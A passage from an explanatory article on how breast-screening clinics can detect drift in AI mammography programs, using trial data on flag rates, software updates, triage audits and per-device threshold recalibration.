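The researchers then ran the program at two London services, where it read 9,266 examinations without influencing anyone's care. They had set its thresholds using images from about eight years earlier. After two weeks they had no follow-up on missed cancers, so they judged the thresholds by the number of flags. They wanted the share of women flagged by the program to be at most 2 percentage points higher than the first human reader's, and the predicted number of arbitrations to stay below 2.5 times the usual level.

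| | First reader, first weeks | Program, first weeks | First reader, after the reset | Program, after the reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Service 1 | 3.8% | 11.3% | 4.7% | 6.7% |
| Service 2 | 5.3% | 12.3% | 4.7% | 10.0% |

The reset met the first target at one service, where the gap fell to exactly 2 points, but left a gap of more than 5 points at the other. The program's ranking was as good as in the historical data, with an AUC of 0.98 for individual breasts. The researchers suspected several causes, including newer machines, a different mix of cases and human readers who had become more specific since 2016. Because human readers can change in this way, a team that sets its program by their flag rate is using a target that can drift.

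In Google's summary of the work, *Improving breast cancer screening workflows with machine learning*, Xi and Golden (2026) count the discovery of the shift as a success for the trial deployment. The discovery was useful, but drift that produces too many flags is the easiest kind to notice, and researchers were watching this program every week.

### An update that changed which cancers the program found

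Developers regularly replace the program with new versions. Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, ran two versions of the commercial program Transpara on the same 117,709 Norwegian examinations. Transpara's maker calibrates it so that about a tenth of examinations get each score from 1 to 10, according to *Results from a Swedish model-based analysis of the cost-effectiveness*. A clinic can therefore check whether about a tenth of its examinations get a score of 10.

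| | Version 1.7 | Version 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| All examinations scored 10 | 10.1% | 10.7% |
| Cancers found at screening, scored 10 (of 737) | 642 | 689 |
| Cancers found between screenings, scored 10 (of 200) | 90 | 89 |
| Human false alarms scored 10 (of 3,071) | 774 | 963 |
| All cancers scored 1 to 7 | 93 | 77 |

The newer version was better overall, with its AUC rising from 0.908 to 0.928. A clinic that tracked only how many women scored 10 would have noticed almost no change. Yet among the 200 cancers that appeared between screenings, 23 rose to a score of 10 and 24 dropped below it.

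Nearly all of the improvement came from cancers that the radiologists had found anyway. The newer version also gave its top score to more of their false alarms, so it had become more like the radiologists. That could be a gain if the newer version replaced one of two readers, but it would probably add little over the older version as an extra check for cancers that both radiologists had missed. Some of those cancers may have been invisible at the time, in which case no update could have found them.

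For rule-out triage, the update looks more useful. With either version, about 68% of examinations score 7 or below. If a clinic closed all of these cases, the update would reduce the number of closed cases with cancer from 93 to 77, but the number whose cancers appeared between screenings would rise from 61 to 67. The two centres used only one model of X-ray machine, so a clinic with other equipment would have to repeat the comparison.

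### What a clinic can see in each arrangement

Every clinic can count its program's flags on the day it makes them. Our program should flag about 58 women in 1,000, though the number will usually vary by chance between 43 and 72. With a threshold half a standard deviation too strict, the program flags about 22, and with one too lenient by the same amount, about 134. A service the size of Aberdeen's would have enough cases to detect either error in under three weeks, if somebody has written down the expected rate and checks it for each machine.

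A clinic cannot detect every failure from the flag rate. Suppose the program stops recognising one kind of tumour and misses 40 cancers in 10,000 women instead of 20, while raising as many false alarms as before. Its flags fall from 575 to 555, a drop that could easily be due to chance. To notice the extra missed cancers, the clinic needs to know which women had cancer, and what it can find out depends on the reading arrangement.

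| Arrangement | What the clinic sees at once | What further tests reveal within weeks | What stays hidden for longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel reading | Both readers' flags and every disagreement | Cancers that one reader flagged and the other missed, if the woman was recalled | Cancers that both missed |
| Advisory reading | The program's flags and how often the person follows them | Cancers among the women the person recalled | Cancers that the person cleared; what the person would have decided alone |
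| Rule-out triage | The share of cases closed | Cancers among the women whom people recalled | All cancers in the closed cases |
| Deferral | The shares cleared, recalled and passed on | False alarms among the women the program recalled | All cancers that the program cleared |
| Human on the loop | The program's actions and the person's interventions | False alarms among the women recalled | Cancers in cleared cases that the person did not check |

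Parallel reading gives the clinic a human judgement to compare with each of the program's. In our example with a correlation of 0.5, the radiologist finds 80 cancers in 10,000 women, and the program should miss 8 of those. If the program's threshold becomes half a standard deviation too strict, it will miss about 20. Aberdeen would need roughly six months to screen 10,000 women. That is slow, but much faster than waiting for missed cancers to appear.

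In advisory reading, radiologists may often agree with the program because it is right, or because they are accepting its errors. A clinic can find out which by having radiologists record some decisions before they see the program's output, as in the paired-error audit described earlier.

Cancers missed at screening eventually appear. According to *Lessons learned from independent external validation of an AI tool*, around one in four breast cancers in the screened British population are found between screening rounds, which are three years apart. A clinic that waited for all of these cancers would need about three years to learn the effects of today's threshold, and by then the software would have been updated once or twice more.

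An interview in Medical Independent about AI in screening recommends running a program silently for one to three months before it goes live. Three months in Aberdeen would include about 4,700 women, which is plenty for measuring the flag rate, but only about 40 cancers. With so few cancers, an estimated sensitivity of 80% would be uncertain by about 12 percentage points either way.

De Vries and colleagues suggest using breast phantoms, artificial breasts that a technician can X-ray repeatedly, to monitor AI programs. *Assessing the robustness of AI lesion risk scores at different exposure settings* applies this idea to Transpara. If the program's score for the same phantom changes after an upgrade, the machine must be the cause. A phantom can't reveal a change in the women or the radiologists.

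### How many closed cases must people read?

Under rule-out triage, a clinic can have people read a random sample of the cases the program closes. At the intended cut-off in our example, the program closes 5,941 of every 10,000 cases, and 1.27 of those are cancers, or about 1 in 4,700. Suppose the clinic wants to know if this rate doubles.

Counts of rare, separate events usually follow what statisticians call a Poisson distribution. If a sample should contain 9 cancers, chance produces 15 or more only about 4% of the time. If the rate has doubled, the sample should contain 18, and the count reaches 15 about 79% of the time. The clinic can therefore treat 15 cancers as its alarm, but it needs a sample large enough to contain 9 at the normal rate:

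9 × 4,700 = about 42,000 closed cases

In a service the size of Aberdeen's, the program would close about 11,000 cases a year. Even by reading all of them, which would defeat the purpose of triage, the service would need nearly four years to collect the sample. Norway's national programme, which screens about 250,000 women a year, could collect it in one year, but only by reading more than a quarter of its closed cases.

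This calculation also assumes that the people reading the sample find every cancer in it. If they find 80%, the sample has to grow to about 53,000. If the closed cancers are hard for people to find too, and the readers catch only 40%, the sample has to exceed 100,000.

A clinic can save work by sampling only the closed cases just below the cut-off. In the two-curve model, the third of closed cases nearest the cut-off contains about three-quarters of the closed cancers, so about 18,000 readings would be enough to detect a doubling there. But this sample would miss any cancers that the program started giving very low scores, which a random sample is meant to find.

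Reading a sample of closed cases is also an inefficient way to detect a simple change in threshold. If the threshold became half a standard deviation too strict, the share of cases closed would rise from 59% to 77%, and the clinic could see this within a day. Sampling is for failures that leave this share unchanged, and small services will probably have to pool their results to detect those.

### What recalibration can repair

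The simplest repair is to reset the threshold. If the clinic only wants to restore the old false-alarm rate, it needs data from very few women with cancer. With 2,000 recent examinations of healthy women, it can set a false-alarm rate of 5% to within about 1 percentage point. It then has to assume that the scores of cancers have shifted in the same way as those of healthy women. Resetting the threshold doesn't change how the program ranks the women, so if an upgrade has made some tumours look like normal tissue, the clinic can catch more of them only by accepting more false alarms.

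To check sensitivity, the clinic needs cases of cancer. Google's researchers estimated that they would need 150 to 200 cancers found at screening, or about 10,000 to 15,000 examinations, to measure the difference between program and human in a subgroup to within 5 percentage points. Grampian found 450 cancers in three years, or about 150 a year, so after an upgrade it might wait a year for enough evidence about one new threshold. In the Grampian study, Kheiron had so few cancers imaged with the new machine software that the researchers had to supply 35 more.

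A clinic that uses the program's probabilities, for deferral or to advise a radiologist, may need to refit them. One method is the correction Epping and colleagues applied to people's estimates, which multiplies the stated log-odds by α and adds β. Changing β can correct for a new prevalence, while α corrects estimates that are too extreme or too cautious. The overconfident program in our deferral example, which counted its evidence twice, would need an α of 0.5 and a β of −2.3. As long as α is positive, refitting doesn't change the women's ranking or the AUC. If the clinic only compares scores with a single threshold, refitting has the same effect as moving the threshold.

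Refitting is least reliable for the very low probabilities on which deferral depends. Our program was to clear women whose risk was below about 1 in 1,100. To check a stated risk of 1 in 1,100, the clinic would need to learn which of thousands of women given that risk had cancer. A formula fitted mainly to more suspicious cases may be badly wrong for these women.

Separate thresholds can help if the error differs between machines or groups of women. Blum and colleagues replaced their single threshold of 23, on a scale of 0 to 100, with a separate one for each device.

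| | Siemens | Philips | GE |
|---|---|---|---|
| New threshold | 37 | 16 | 30 |
| Women flagged at the single threshold | 23.5% | 5.0% | 22.7% |
| Women flagged at the new threshold | 12.9% | 8.4% | 17.2% |
| Sensitivity at the single threshold | 90.5% | 65.7% | 90.5% |
| Sensitivity at the new threshold | 87.8% | 77.1% | 90.5% |
| Sensitivity of human double reading | 83.8% | 94.3% | 95.2% |

Overall, the program flagged nearly a third fewer women and found one or two more cancers. Blum and colleagues still judged its performance on the Philips device poor, and suggested that a clinic may have to stop using a program on some machines. That judgement is based on only 35 cancers, of which the program flagged 27 and the human readers found 33. The comparison also favours the humans, because only women they recalled could have a cancer confirmed at screening. Schurz and colleagues found that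 three other programs ranked images from Philips machines better than those from GE, so a clinic can't assume that if one program performs poorly on a machine, every other program will too.

Each extra threshold also divides the cancers into smaller groups. Blum and colleagues had 21 cancers for the GE device, and the 95% confidence interval for the program's sensitivity on that device ran from 70% to 99%. They chose the thresholds and measured the results on the same mammograms, so the benefit would probably be smaller in new patients. Dividing women by ethnicity can also leave few cancers in a group, even in a large study. Google's researchers collected more than 100,000 examinations but had only 21 cancers among women of mixed ethnicity.

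If the program's ranking of cases has deteriorated, the developer may have to retrain it, and the clinic then has to recheck every threshold. None of these repairs makes a program find the cancers that its human partner misses, unless the program already ranks those cancers above most healthy cases. The repairs also don't stop people from changing how they use the program.

*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* warns that a program's version and calibration both change during a screening contract. A sensible contract would therefore require notice of any update to the program or the X-ray machines, and state who may reset the threshold. The Grampian study concluded that many centres would lack the data or expertise to adjust the threshold themselves, and recommended a national framework with shared datasets. Services with the same machines and software could then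 pool their cancer cases and reach 150 far sooner than Aberdeen could alone.
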